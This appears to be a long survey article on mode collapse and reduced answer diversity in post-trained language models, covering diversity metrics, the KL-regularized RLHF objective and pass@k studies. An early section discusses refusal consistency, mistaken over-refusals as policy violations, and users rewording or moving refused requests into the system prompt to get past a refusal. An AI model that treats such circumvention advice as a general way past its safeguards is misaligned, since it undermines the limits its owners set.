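The index applies only to the decision, so the wording of a refusal can vary without affecting the score. It also doesn't distinguish refusing from complying. A model that complied 20 times out of 20 would score 1 as well, and Gemma 3 12B, the most stable of the four, refused least often. Designers want decisions to be concentrated on the right answer, which concentration alone doesn't ensure.

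For a request that the assistant should always refuse, the collision ratio works better than entropy, provided that the target is what the designers want. If all refusals count as one kind of answer, two answers from the target always match, so the target's match rate is 1. An assistant that refuses 99 percent of the time has a match rate of 0.98, which gives a ratio of 0.98. Because the ratio is slightly below 1, the assistant's answers to this prompt vary slightly too much (over-dispersion), which is the opposite of mode collapse.

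### Cases near the line

The distinction depends on knowing which answers a provider prohibits, which is sometimes unclear. Larsen's models responded least consistently in such cases. Requests involving copyrighted material had an average stability of only 0.57, compared with 0.99 for requests about self-harm. Larsen suggests that the models had no consistent standard for whether reproducing a protected text counts as harm. If a user asks for several different answers in such a case, some may be permitted and others prohibited.

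Dark fiction is a common example. A novelist who finds that the assistant's murderers are all remorseful and a little too polite may ask for one who isn't, which is a request for variety. OpenAI classifies extreme gore as "sensitive content" and allows it in appropriate artistic contexts. It classifies material such as detailed instructions for making weapons as "restricted content" and doesn't allow it even in artistic or historical contexts. If the novelist asks for both a crueler murderer and a working recipe for the murderer's explosives, only the first part of the request is legitimate.

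Whether the same request counts as a jailbreak can also depend on the company and the date, because companies set their own rules and revise them. OpenAI wrote in the 2025 edition that it was exploring how to allow erotica and gore for adults, so an attempted jailbreak under one edition may be an ordinary request under a later one. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a further edition in August 2026, with changes that mainly concern other matters, such as how the assistant should relate to teenagers.

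Contested opinions are usually less dangerous than they look. An assistant that keeps returning to one side of a political argument may just have learned a default, even if it seems to be withholding the other side. When OpenAI announced a revision of the Model Spec, it encouraged thoughtful answers to politically and culturally sensitive questions, without an agenda, and contrasted these with detailed instructions for building a bomb, which the model should never give. Asking for the neglected side of an argument is therefore well within the rules.

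OpenAI's limits on political persuasion depend on the audience, not the opinion. The assistant should write a speech for the general public in favor of a candidate, but it should not write a letter that plays on one neighbor's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. In a harder example, a father of two describes himself and asks the assistant to change his mind about a candidate. OpenAI wants the assistant to give general arguments for the other side without exploiting what the man has revealed about himself. It counts both a tailored attack on the candidate and a flat refusal as violations of its rules.

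Refusals can also be violations in plainer cases. OpenAI's examples include an assistant that won't translate a question about whether cannabis is legal, and one that won't give out the phone number of the mayor's office. Context can change the right reply even when the information is identical. If someone asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one meter, the assistant should answer 4.19 cubic meters. If the person adds that they want to buy enough explosives to build it, the assistant should refuse to calculate the volume.

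People who meet a mistaken refusal often reword the request. For verbalized sampling, VentureBeat passes on the advice to put a refused instruction in the system prompt, where developers set general instructions for a model. Vassilev and colleagues define enabling misuse as circumventing restrictions that a system's owner has imposed, and no owner has restricted coffee jokes. Rewording such a request therefore helps the model do what its owner wanted, although NIST's definition, read literally, might cover it because the user is trying to get around a refusal. Users can't always tell whether a refusal is mistaken, because mistaken and correct refusals may be worded identically. In that case, the provider's published rules are a better guide than the model's reply.

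## How sameness is measured and how large it is

How varied a model's answers appear depends heavily on the rule for comparing them. If a model tells the same coffee joke twice in different words, the texts differ, but most people would call them the same answer.

### Wording, meaning and contradiction

The simplest measure counts distinct word sequences. Suppose a model answers a question twice, with "I take my coffee black" and "I take my coffee cold". Each answer has four pairs of neighboring words, but the answers begin the same way, so the eight pairs include only five different ones, a share of 5/8, or about 0.63. Researchers usually average the results for single words, pairs and longer sequences, and correct for length, since long texts reuse words. The measure responds only to wording, so a model scores well if it rephrases the same joke ten times and loses points if it tells ten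 different jokes that all begin "Why did the coffee".

Embeddings represent meaning rather than wording, so they handle paraphrase better. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. The diversity score is 1 minus the average similarity across all pairs of answers. If three answers have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, the average is 0.77 and the score is 0.23. But similarity also reflects topic, length and style, so it is hard to tell from a score of 0.23 how many different ideas the answers contain.

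Contradiction scores rely on a model that judges whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A set of answers scores higher if it contains more contradictions and fewer implications. The method suits opinions and summaries but is nearly useless for jokes, because a joke about a tired barista neither implies nor contradicts a joke about decaf.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) used all three measures in an early controlled comparison, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries, then trained the resulting SFT model with RLHF, using a reward model built from about 64,000 human comparisons. For each of 500 posts, they drew 16 summaries at a temperature of 1. The RLHF model's summaries were much less varied than the SFT model's in both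 wording and embeddings, but the contradiction scores showed no meaningful difference. RLHF apparently narrowed how the model summarized a post without making its summaries more consistent with one another.

Kirk and colleagues also compared summaries of different posts and found the RLHF model only slightly less varied than the SFT model. They took this as evidence that the RLHF model favored a certain style whatever the post. In early tests on general instructions, they saw no meaningful difference between the two models. They suspected that the measures, designed for answers of about a sentence, worked badly on longer ones, and RLHF models also tend to write more. When they raised β to hold the RLHF model closer to the SFT model, diversity fell instead of rising.

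This comparison shows what RLHF adds to SFT, but it doesn't show how far either model had moved from the base model. Karouzos and colleagues applied four diversity measures to 13 Olmo 3 models and found that the same training method affected diversity differently depending on the data.

The result also depends on whether researchers measure the variety of a model's next-token predictions or of its complete outputs. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates the two and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect them differently. The Conjecture researchers and their critics disagreed over the same distinction in 2023.

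### Counting effective answers

A collision is a match between two independent answers to the same prompt. If a model produces the four coffee jokes with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the chance that two answers are both joke A is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. The chances for the other jokes are 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, so the collision probability is 0.30. Four equally likely jokes would have a collision probability of 1/4, and ten would have 1/10. Dividing 1 by the collision probability therefore gives an effective number of answers, here about 3.3.

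Suppose training changes the probabilities to 0.84, 0.15, 0.01 and 0. The collision probability rises to about 0.73, and the effective number of jokes falls to 1.4. If the original probabilities are the target, the collision ratio is 0.73 divided by 0.30, or about 2.4, so the effective number of jokes is about two-fifths of its target value.

For human populations, researchers have to estimate the collision probability from a sample. If ten people each choose one of the four jokes, and the jokes get four, three, two and one votes, then 10 of the 45 possible pairs of people chose the same joke, so the estimate is 0.22. Adding up the squared shares would give 0.30, which is too high for a sample this small because it also pairs each person with themselves.

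Long answers almost never match exactly, so Skobelev and colleagues also allow partial matches. To compare two computer programs, they remove comments, standardize the names of variables and represent each program as a tree. They then count the edits needed to turn one tree into the other. Two trees with 20 parts each that are ten edits apart have a similarity of 1 − 10/40, or 0.75. The average similarity replaces the collision probability, so any fault in the similarity score carries over to the ratio.

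Squaring the probabilities also gives rare answers very little weight. If the model stopped telling joke C and told joke B instead, its collision probability would rise only from 0.728 to 0.731 and the ratio would barely change, even though anyone who liked joke C would notice the loss.

The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in 2023, is another effective number of answers, and it gives rare ones more weight. The calculation starts with a table of the similarities between all pairs of answers, including each answer's similarity of 1 to itself. Dividing every entry by the number of answers gives a matrix whose eigenvalues add up to 1 and can be treated as the probabilities of separate ideas. The score is the exponential of their entropy. If answers are either identical or completely different, the eigenvalues are the shares of each distinct answer, so ten jokes in the proportions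 4, 3, 2 and 1 score 3.6. Two answers with a similarity of 0.8 have eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, and together count as 1.4 answers. The score's accuracy depends on how well the similarities are measured, and it can't exceed the number of answers in the sample.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses a related measure called effective rank. It ignores what the answers have in common and counts the directions in which their embeddings vary, so it can make a narrow set of answers look varied. Of twelve metaphor topics, "time" had the most similar answers within each model, yet effective rank ranked it as one of the two most varied. Most answers compared time to a river, and the small differences between them pointed in many directions.

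When a prompt's valid answers are known, researchers can measure coverage, the share of those answers that a model gives. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) includes prompts of this type, such as naming an African capital or rolling an imaginary 20-sided die. In the paper's examples, GPT-4o rolled 14, 17, 15, 17 and 13. That covers four of the twenty faces, close to the average of 4.5 for five rolls of a fair die. But all five rolls fell within a span of five numbers, which would happen with a fair die only about once in ninety sets of five rolls. Coverage doesn't measure such patterns. It also rises with the number of draws, and it requires a complete list of valid answers, which doesn't exist for prompts such as a request for a coffee joke.

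| Measure | Probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | Probabilities 0.84, 0.15, 0.01, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Collision probability | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Effective answers, from collisions | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Effective answers, Vendi score with exact matches | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Average number of jokes covered in ten draws | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Jokes covered in unlimited draws | 4 | 3 |

### Plots and emotions

A set of stories can score as diverse in wording and embeddings even if every story follows the same course, as with the GPT model whose stories kept ending at a wedding party. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes two measures designed to detect this sameness. The model receives the start of a story, up to the first turning point, and finishes it. One measure compares where the later turning points fall in different versions. The other scores the emotional intensity of each sentence and compares the resulting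 curves.

Such measures can change how a training method is judged. The 2026 study *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that emotional arcs and types of opening still collapsed in stories by models whose post-training was designed to preserve diversity. Developers had judged these training methods by wording and embeddings, so the methods could have improved those scores without fixing the sameness that a reader would notice. The study covers only these two patterns and calls its diagnosis of the cause preliminary.

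*Narrative Flattening* (2026), which examines how post-training narrows theme, feeling and style in fiction, similarly argues that measures of word reuse and embedding distance do not identify which qualities of a story are worth preserving. Measures of plot and emotion do, but only for qualities that someone has thought to look for.

### Aligned models compared with base models

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, chose tasks in which predictability is a clear disadvantage. They compared the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter base versions of Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions of each. One was Meta's assistant, Llama-Instruct. The other three came from Tulu 3, an open training recipe, and were taken after SFT, after DPO and after the final reinforcement learning stage.

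In the first test, each model was asked for a random integer from 0 to 10 until it had given 1,500 valid answers. The base models' answers were fairly even, though 7 was already the most common. The aligned models chose 7 far more often, and Llama-Instruct chose it most of the time. By a standard measure, the aligned models' answers were roughly ten times as far from an even spread as the base models' answers, or more.

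When West and Potts asked for ten numbers in a row, the totals for each number became much more even. At 70 billion parameters, three of the four aligned models came closer to an even spread than the base model did, but they did so by avoiding repeats. Ten random draws from eleven numbers usually include about three repeats, and only about one sequence in 650 has none. The base models most often produced three repeats, as a random process does, while every aligned model most often produced none. Some of the aligned models would therefore have appeared more random than their base model if only the totals had been measured.

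The models also played rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek against a program that had access to their probabilities and always played the best reply to their most likely move. The scores below are for the 70-billion-parameter models and show the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| Model | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0.0 | 71.4 |
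| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, after SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, after DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

SFT lowered the model's score by only 6 points in rock-paper-scissors but by 45 in hide-and-seek, where DPO then lowered it by another 36. The base model was already far from random in both games, so post-training worsened an existing weakness.

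To test creativity, people made 720 pairwise comparisons of four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. The base model wrote the poem judged most original on all four topics, but never the one judged most pleasant, and it wrote the overall favorite on only one topic. Across the poems, preference had a correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. The test was small, with five poems per model on each topic, and picking winners measures a model's best poem rather than its typical one. Originality also isn't the same as diversity, since a model could write the same original poem every time.

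### Models compared with people

A group of people can give varied answers for two reasons. If you ask for the color of "obligation", everyone may waver between gray and brown, or half the group may always choose gray and the other half brown. The totals could be identical, but people think differently from one another only in the second case. *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) distinguishes these cases. It uses human data in which each participant chose from 88 colors for a word and later chose again for the same word, so the researchers could compare variation within individuals with variation across the group.

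In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy and colleagues simulated groups of individuals with ten open models by changing the temperature or the text before the question. No model matched the human score of 15.82 for differences between individuals. Aligned versions scored about the same as their unaligned counterparts or lower, except for the Gemma models when the temperature was varied. In a second task, which asked questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, only a few unaligned models reached the human level. The researchers conclude that aligned models generally show less conceptual diversity than versions with only instruction fine-tuning. But most of the unaligned models also fell short of the human level, so alignment can't explain the whole gap.

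Zhang, Diddee and colleagues tested 20 models on 1,100 prompts that invite varied answers. They wrote 100 of the prompts themselves and took the rest from real conversations with ChatGPT. Two answers count as different if someone who had read one would benefit from reading the other, so changing the characters' names in a story isn't enough. They labeled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier agreed with their labels on 79 percent of the remaining 100 pairs according to the main text, but 71 percent according to an appendix. The counts below are therefore approximate.

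One study drew ten answers to each prompt at a temperature of 1 and counted the different ones. It also calculated a utility score for a user who asks for another answer 80 percent of the time. Repeated answers score 0, and a reward model grades new ones from 1 to 10. Ten different, perfect answers would score 10 overall, and one perfect answer given ten times would score about 2.2.

| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Utility |
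|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored little more than a model that repeats one excellent answer. Llama 3.2 1B gave the most varied answers but had a low utility score, so many of its answers were probably different but not good. Smaller models often gave more varied answers than larger ones in the same family. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) similarly reports that answers vary less in meaning as models grow, but only after post-training.

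Eight of the researchers answered the 100 prompts, and their answers varied more than those of most of the models. They named eight different cars when asked for the best one to buy in 2023, whereas GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five printed examples. The eight researchers worked or studied at the same institution, so a broader group would probably have varied more. The comparison includes no base models, so it measures how narrow the assistants are but not how much of that narrowness comes from post-training.

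The survey comparison by Skobelev and colleagues includes Qwen3.5, a model family released in February 2026. Before further fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter version showed mode collapse, while the 2-billion-parameter version came close to human respondents in variety. On programming problems, both versions varied more than human programmers.

### The Artificial Hivemind

The largest of these studies, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), also compared models with one another. The researchers collected 26,070 open-ended queries from real conversations with ChatGPT, selected 100, and drew 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, concentrating on 25 of them. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to a query had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the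 same motto for a self-help page, word for word: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

For each query, Jiang and colleagues also pooled all 1,250 answers and picked out the 50 most alike. On average, these came from about eight models, so the models overlap but are not interchangeable. The 50 answers would all have come from one model if every model had its own distinctive answers, and from about 22, by Schaeffer and colleagues' calculation, if it made no difference which model had written an answer.

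The similarity scores are harder to interpret. A score of 0.8 is far above the 0.1 to 0.2 measured for answers to unrelated queries, but this is partly because any two sensible answers to the same query share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues call the lower figure only a reference for the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues looked for a fairer comparison in answers to the same query that expressed different ideas. They found these pairs by grouping the embeddings and, separately, by having a language model label each answer's main idea. With either method, the typical similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72.

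A set of answers with an average similarity of 0.8 can therefore contain more than one idea. For example, if answers with the same idea had a similarity of 0.9 and answers with different ideas had 0.7, the average would be 0.8 when only half the pairs shared an idea. But the effect remains under the fairer comparison. In one of the tests by Jiang and colleagues, 61 percent of pairs had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 20 to 32 percent of the pairs with different ideas.

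Jiang and colleagues illustrate the hivemind with metaphors about time. When they plotted the embeddings in two dimensions, the metaphors formed two visible groups, a larger one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to, using answers from 43 of the original study's models. Rivers appeared in 90.2 percent of the answers and weaving in only 3.3 percent, and the rest made many other comparisons. Schaeffer and colleagues reject the description of two groups but do not dispute that the answers are concentrated.

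They also ran their own test of 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from early 2026. Across twelve topics, answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, so the effect persisted in newer models. Of the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor for time, 85.1 percent used a river. This implies a collision probability of at least 0.72, or at most 1.4 effective answers, which is about as narrow as the collapsed set of jokes.

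But time was an unusually narrow topic. Across all twelve topics, the most common idea accounted for 48 percent of the answers the labeling model could classify. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, so a human sample might be narrow too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts but did not use them as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

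## The view that the training objective causes the narrowing

Some researchers think reinforcement learning narrows the range of a model's answers because its objective favors a narrow range. If they are right, better data and more computing power won't solve the problem, because even a training run that optimized the objective perfectly would produce a model that repeats itself.

### The objective and its solution

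RLHF maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. For each prompt, exactly one distribution of answers achieves the maximum:

final probability = starting probability × exp(reward / β) ÷ Z

Here exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The reward thus acts as a multiplier on each answer's starting probability. DPO aims for the same solution.

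Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels out when you compare two answers. The final ratio of their probabilities is the starting ratio times exp(reward gap / β). Suppose jokes A and B are equally likely at the start and A's reward is higher by 0.1. With a β of 0.05, the multiplier is exp(2), or about 7.4, and the jokes end at about 88 to 12. With a β of 0.02, it is exp(5), or about 148, and they end at about 99 to 1. If the rewards are equal, the multiplier is 1 for any β, so the starting proportions don't change.

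When both the rewards and the starting probabilities differ, β determines which matters more. In the next table, joke D has the lowest starting probability, but its reward is 0.1 higher than that of the other three.

| | Start | β = 1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke A | 0.400 | 0.396 | 0.244 | 0.025 |
| Joke B | 0.300 | 0.297 | 0.183 | 0.019 |
| Joke C | 0.200 | 0.198 | 0.122 | 0.013 |
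| Joke D | 0.100 | 0.109 | 0.451 | 0.943 |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.85 | 1.86 | 1.83 | 0.40 |

With a β of 1, the model keeps its variety but hardly learns that joke D is better. With a β of 0.02, it produces almost nothing but joke D. Jokes A and D are equally likely when β is about 0.072. These values depend on the scale of the rewards. If all the rewards were ten times as large, β would also have to be ten times as large to give the same result.

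### Targets with a single peak

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues use this solution to ask whether a perfectly trained model would give varied answers. They call a solution varied, or multimodal, if every high-reward answer has a high probability. They argue that common settings rule out such a solution in two ways.

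A weak penalty combined with unequal rewards can give the target distribution a single peak. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a penalty weight (β) of 0.001 as common. At that value, if two answers were equally likely before training and their rewards differ by 0.1, the target makes the higher-reward answer more than 10^43 times as likely as the other, even if people would barely notice the difference in quality.

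The objective can also cause narrowing when correct answers earn equal rewards but start with unequal probabilities, which is typical when a program checks the answers. Suppose a starting model solves a math problem by a common method 30 percent of the time and by a rare method 3 percent of the time, and gets it wrong the rest of the time. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, a β of 0.1 nearly eliminates the wrong answers and leaves the two methods at about 91 and 9 percent. The common method is still ten times as likely as the rare one, and lowering β removes more of the wrong answers without changing that ratio.

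So when good answers earn equal rewards, the objective preserves an existing imbalance among them but does not add to it. Some of that imbalance may come from supervised fine-tuning, which the Olmo 3 models trained by reinforcement learning alone did not undergo.

These results describe the exact optimum for a model that can represent any distribution. They don't show how close a real training run gets to it. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across a range of values of β, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended with the model giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model already preferred.

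This is a clear case of mode collapse, but the solution doesn't fully explain it. Both numbers earned the same reward, so a perfectly trained model would have kept the starting ratio of 1s to 2s. Unless the starting model almost never wrote a 2, the runs collapsed further than the solution predicts, and any run that ended with only 2s went in the wrong direction.

Other researchers blame the narrowing on the type of KL divergence. RLHF uses the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the trained model's own answers, so it barely penalizes the model for never giving some of the target's answers. The forward KL divergence averages over the target's answers and heavily penalizes a model that misses any of them. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, attribute the loss of diversity to the reverse version. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) does too, and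 adds an approximation of the forward version to the training objective. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also recommend replacing the usual divergence with others.

GX-Chen and colleagues disagree. They argue that reverse KL is known for favoring a single peak because it was used with models too simple to fit their target, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks. If a model can match both peaks, doing so brings either divergence to zero. They also work out the solution for training with a forward KL penalty and find that it also leaves equally rewarded answers in their starting proportions.

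*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a position between these two. It attributes mode collapse to the reverse KL divergence, but specifically under misspecification, when the model cannot match the target exactly. The disagreement is therefore partly about how closely real language models can match their targets, which can't be determined from the mathematics alone.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards to get a varied target. They pick the good answer that is most likely under the starting model, then raise the reward of every other good answer by just enough to offset its lower starting probability. If all four jokes have a reward of 1 and β is 0.05, joke A stays at 1, while B rises to 1.014, C to 1.035 and D to 1.069. The solution then gives each joke a probability of 0.25.

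In the test with 1 and 2, many runs with these adjusted rewards came close to an even split. The results on creative questions were less clear. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B gave an average of 4.01 distinct answers per question. After training with two standard algorithms, it gave 3.96 and 3.88, and with the adjusted rewards it gave 4.14 or 4.62, depending on the type of KL penalty. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.25, so ordinary training caused no clear loss by this measure, and even the larger gain could be partly chance.

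### How a small majority becomes near-total dominance

A reward gap can reflect disagreement between people rather than a difference in quality. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked to suggest a drink, either coffee or tea. If 51 percent of raters prefer coffee, an accurate reward model scores coffee about 0.04 higher. A model trained to maximize reward with no penalty will suggest coffee every time, because each suggestion of tea lowers its average reward.

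A KL penalty weakens this effect by an amount that depends on β. The next table shows how often the trained model suggests coffee if it starts out evenly divided.

| Raters who prefer coffee | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |

When β is 1 and the starting model is evenly divided, the trained model matches the raters' preferences exactly. But starting models are rarely so balanced. Suppose one suggests coffee 90 percent of the time and 70 percent of raters prefer tea. With β still at 1, the trained model will suggest coffee 79 percent of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this bias "preference collapse", in which the model practically disregards the minority's preference.

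They prove that standard RLHF does not in general reproduce the raters' proportions, even with a perfect reward model, and that switching to another divergence of the same family doesn't remove the bias. The proof assumes that the model can represent any distribution, that training finds the exact optimum, and that raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, the usual formula for turning reward differences into preferences. If raters have a typicality bias, the same arithmetic amplifies it too.

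Whether this counts as a fault depends on what the model is for. Xiao and colleagues want answers to match people's preferences only where there is no single correct answer. They also acknowledge that real reward models tend to overfit their training data. When they do, β partly corrects the scale of the rewards, and the bias it causes may be fairly small.

Their experimental evidence for preference collapse is weaker than their mathematical argument. They sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that the starting model usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more moderate. They suggest length may be the reason. Each additional token lowers a text's probability, so the longer answer in a pair is usually far less likely, even when both express the same opinion.

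Xiao and colleagues' method replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which in theory reproduces the raters' proportions exactly. In practice, it made OPT-1.3B's text unreadable, and one reply from Llama-2-7B consisted of the word "thank" repeated hundreds of times. They therefore restored the KL penalty for text to which the starting model assigns low probability. Llama-2-7B then matched the reward model's preferences better than after standard RLHF, though still imperfectly, with a divergence of 1.57 instead of 2.23.

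### The expected-return argument

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the expected return, a part of the objective that most people take for granted. The expected return is the average reward, calculated by multiplying each answer's reward by its probability and adding the results.

A language model computes the probability of each answer from a score, and training changes these scores. Sinha and colleagues show that, in a simplified model of training, an answer's score changes at a rate equal to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The rate depends on probability because the model is trained on answers it produces, so more probable answers are used more often. If two answers earn the same above-average reward, the score of the more probable one therefore rises faster.

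For example, suppose a model gives one correct answer with probability 0.3, another correct answer with probability 0.2, and a wrong answer with probability 0.5. The average reward is 0.5, so both correct answers are 0.5 above average. Their scores rise at rates of 0.15 and 0.10. Solving the equations shows how the lead grows:

| Share of all answers that are correct | Share of correct answers that are the more common one |
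|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 60% |
| 99% | 83% |
| 99.9% | 93% |

The more common answer's share keeps rising toward 100 percent, but more and more slowly, because the average reward approaches the reward that answer earns. The solution with a KL penalty would have kept the two correct answers at 60 to 40. This shift toward the more common answer could explain why most of GX-Chen and colleagues' runs ended with a single number even though both numbers earned the same reward.

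The theorem covers less than the abstract suggests. It assumes that each outcome has its own adjustable score and that training is continuous and free of noise. In a real language model, the answers share weights, so training on one also changes others. The proof's objective also has no KL penalty. Sinha and colleagues say the result holds regardless of such a penalty, but adding one changes the equation. With any positive β, the penalty eventually balances the effect of the reward, at the solution given above.

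The abstract also describes the log ratio of two answers' probabilities as changing in proportion to the difference in their rewards. In the theorem, the rate of change also depends on the probabilities themselves, so for a while a common answer can become more likely relative to a rare one with a slightly higher reward.

The experiments come closer to real training. In one, a program moved across a grid to either of two goals with equal rewards. It could reach one goal by 35 paths and the other by 7. Sinha and colleagues trained it with GRPO, an algorithm that compares each reward with the average of its group, and added a bonus for entropy. The program found both goals early on but eventually went to the one with 35 paths nearly every time.

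Sinha and colleagues also trained Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, on puzzles with several valid answers, this time with a KL penalty. In one puzzle, the model had to propose diagrams of cause and effect that fitted some observations. After ordinary GRPO, its answers covered 16 percent of the valid diagrams. When they divided each answer's reward by how often that answer appeared in the group, coverage rose to 44 percent. The method requires a rule for deciding when two answers are the same. Such a rule is simple to write for diagrams but much harder for jokes.

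### One attempt and many attempts

The most extensive evidence on this question comes from models trained on mathematics or programming with automatically checked rewards. Researchers measure these models with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

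Training can raise a model's score when it gets one attempt at each problem but lower its score when it gets many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10 percent of the time. Its pass@1 is 10 percent, and its pass@256 is practically 100 percent. If training makes the model solve the first problem every time and the second never, both scores become 50 percent. A user who asks once is much more likely to get a correct answer, but asking again no longer helps with the second problem.

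Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with few attempts, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of math problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent with one attempt but steadily fell with 256 attempts.

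With enough attempts, a model may guess the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest elementary math problems that each model had solved. The base model had produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. On a 2024 competition exam, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could.

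They concluded that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions already within its reach but does not teach it new ones. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek R1, did better than its base model however many attempts each was given.

Several papers from 2026 respond to this conclusion. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accept that pass@256 falls but dispute what the fall means. During training, a model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the estimated chance of success per attempt is 1/8, which puts pass@256 at almost 100 percent. Further training on that problem can barely improve pass@256, but it can still narrow the model's answers.

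Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on a set of math problems. Between the fifth epoch and the last, its average single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) on two harder tests rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. Most of the benefit had come early, and the later training mainly reduced coverage.

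Chen and colleagues also tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of them during training, but it stopped solving a larger number of other problems, so the total number solved fell. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

This weakens the claim that such training never extends what a model can solve, although 256 failures don't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77 percent chance of failing 256 times in a row. Some of the newly solvable problems may therefore have had rare solutions that training made common. The experiments also used only models of about 7 billion parameters and a single training set.

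*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that ordinary training has difficulty with problems on which every attempt fails, because there is no correct reasoning to reinforce. These are also the problems that most require new reasoning. The paper reports that a curriculum can take a model beyond the limits of its base model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends letting the model's answers narrow on easy problems, where this helps, but preserving their entropy on borderline ones.

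The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the debate unresolved and suggests that the outcome depends on how close the base model is to solving the task. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports the narrower view for arithmetic. It found that training changed the distribution of outputs but did not reshape how the model internally represents reasoning errors.

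Both sides of the dispute about new abilities agree that ordinary training with checked rewards can make a model lose correct solutions it could once produce, so the fall in pass@256 matters for mode collapse either way.

### Whether the KL penalty should prevent this

The KL penalty is meant to keep a model close to where it started, so one might expect it to keep the model's entropy close to its starting value too. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states this objection formally. Because the multiplier exp(reward/β) is never zero, the solution gives every answer some probability if the starting model does. The paper concludes that the model cannot collapse onto a few answers.

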